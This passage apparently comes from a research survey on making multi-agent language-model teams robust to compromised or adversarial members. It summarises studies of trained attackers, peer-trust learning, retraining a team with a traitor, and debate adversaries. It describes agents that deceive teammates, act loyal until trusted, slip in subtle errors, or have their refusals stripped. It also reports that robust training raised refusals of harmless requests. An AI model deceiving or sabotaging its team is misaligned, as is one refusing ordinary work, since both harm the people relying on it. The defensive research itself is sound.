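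Evolving prompts takes less compute than training an attacker, but the new prompts are edits and combinations of old ones. A trained attacker can write a different prompt for each situation and change its approach as the defence improves. Teams trained against AdvEvo-MARL's learning attackers did about 12% better under NetSafe than teams trained on a fixed pool of prompts, and slightly better under the other two attacks. This comparison doesn't settle whether training attackers works better than evolving prompts, because a fixed pool is a weaker opponent than an evolving one.

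Joint training also seems more stable than earlier reports suggested. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained one attacker model against one defender with GRPO, and the defender stayed helpful on ordinary requests. Removing the curriculum made the defender less safe, which the paper attributes to a weaker attacker. Weak adversaries cause the same problem in RARL. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace such contests to generative adversarial networks (2014), in which one network makes fake images and another learns to detect them. RARL later applied the idea to robot control. Most of the language-model examples they list have a single defender, while AdvEvo-MARL trains a team.

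### Learning whom to trust

Neither Evo-MARL nor AdvEvo-MARL explicitly rewards agents for identifying which teammate is compromised. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the belief network in EIR-MAPPO. An agent saw how two peers had answered five earlier questions, one always correctly and the other always wrongly, and then saw their answers to a new question.

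Agents rewarded only for their own final answer made little use of this record. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' reliability at test time, accuracy barely changed for agents that could read the peers' reasoning. These agents also deferred to their peers too easily. When both peers were wrong, a trained Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, below the 64.9% it reached when trained to work alone.

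Their remedy splits the task into two steps. The agent first sees only the record and receives a reward of 1 for naming the most reliable peer. It then sees its own summary of the record, the new question and the peers' answers, and receives a separate reward for a correct answer. When the agent instead saw everything at once and received both rewards, accuracy with answer-only peers fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it guessed the reliable peer from cues in the current answers.

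In a harder test, Qwen3-30B wrote the messages of four peers, and three of the messages contained subtle errors. On general-knowledge questions, a trained Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% with the two-step method and 78.9% without the record. On difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 52.5%, the same as when it worked alone. The scores are rough because the test sets had only 90 and 40 questions. They show that a small model can sometimes resist deceptive messages from a larger one, although it had practised on messages of the same kind.

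An attacker can also exploit trust based on a peer's record by acting loyal until it is trusted. Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two-step method without extra training, lost more than 40 points when the reliable peer turned bad. The setup also guarantees that exactly one peer is reliable, which a real team can't assume.

### Retraining a team that contains a traitor

Chen and colleagues replaced one of four Qwen3-8B agents with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. They trained all four without using knowledge of which one was compromised. They ran the team eight times on each request and trained each agent to prefer its messages from runs that ended well (a safe answer to a harmful request, or a correct answer to an ordinary one) over its messages from runs that ended badly. A preferred message also had to be harmless itself if the request was harmful, or not a refusal if the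 request was ordinary.

In one version a central trainer updates a shared model. In another, each agent trains its own copy and the copies regularly reconcile their weights. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Layout | Before training | Members trained separately | Central training | Copies that reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of four | 42.8% | 41.5% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
| Three analysts and a synthesiser | 52.8% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |

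Coordinated training helped, but it also made the teams more cautious. With reconciled copies, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.4% to 10.4% in the chain and from 8.4% to 13.6% in the other layout. Maths accuracy changed by less than half a point.

These results show a team being repaired, because the compromised member was trained too. A real attacker would keep its own model unchanged and could send bad weights to corrupt its teammates' copies. The compromised member was probably also a mild threat, since *Learning to Attack and Defend* found that removing a model's refusals did not produce an effective attacker, at least for small models.

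### What carries over from game-playing agents

Several lessons from game-playing agents seem to carry over. Attackers that learn prepare a team better than fixed ones, members benefit from training together, and robustness can make a team too cautious. But finding the worst attack is much harder with text. A StarCraft unit has a short list of actions, so ROMANCE can force it to take the one its network scores lowest, while a language model has too many possible messages to list.

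The attacks also differ in aim. A traitor in StarCraft tries to make the team lose, but the attack tests of Evo-MARL and AdvEvo-MARL count only harmful output, so a member that slips an error into a calculation would pass as safe. Of the trained agents discussed here, only those of Zhou and colleagues faced peers that tried to make them give wrong answers.

None of these team studies reports training a new attacker against the finished, frozen team, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than their figures suggest. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) gives one reason for concern about persistent attackers. It simulates a New York in which language-model agents train over several generations among adversarial ones. Agents resisted malicious advice more than 90% of the time at first, but the lowest overall susceptibility in any run was 70.7%.

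A team that has trained only against malicious text has had no practice with new kinds of attack, such as attacks through the learned internal signals that some teams exchange instead of text. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that the links that carry these signals can make a team unsafe even when its agents are unchanged. Retraining the links with different rewards repaired much of the damage.

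Testing for sabotage of the task itself can start with prompting alone. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) prompts one debater to defend a plausible wrong answer, under the same length limit as the other debaters. The experiments include such an adversary only once it reliably gives wrong answers. A tester could then replace the adversary with a more capable model and train it against the frozen team with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the team's final answer is wrong.
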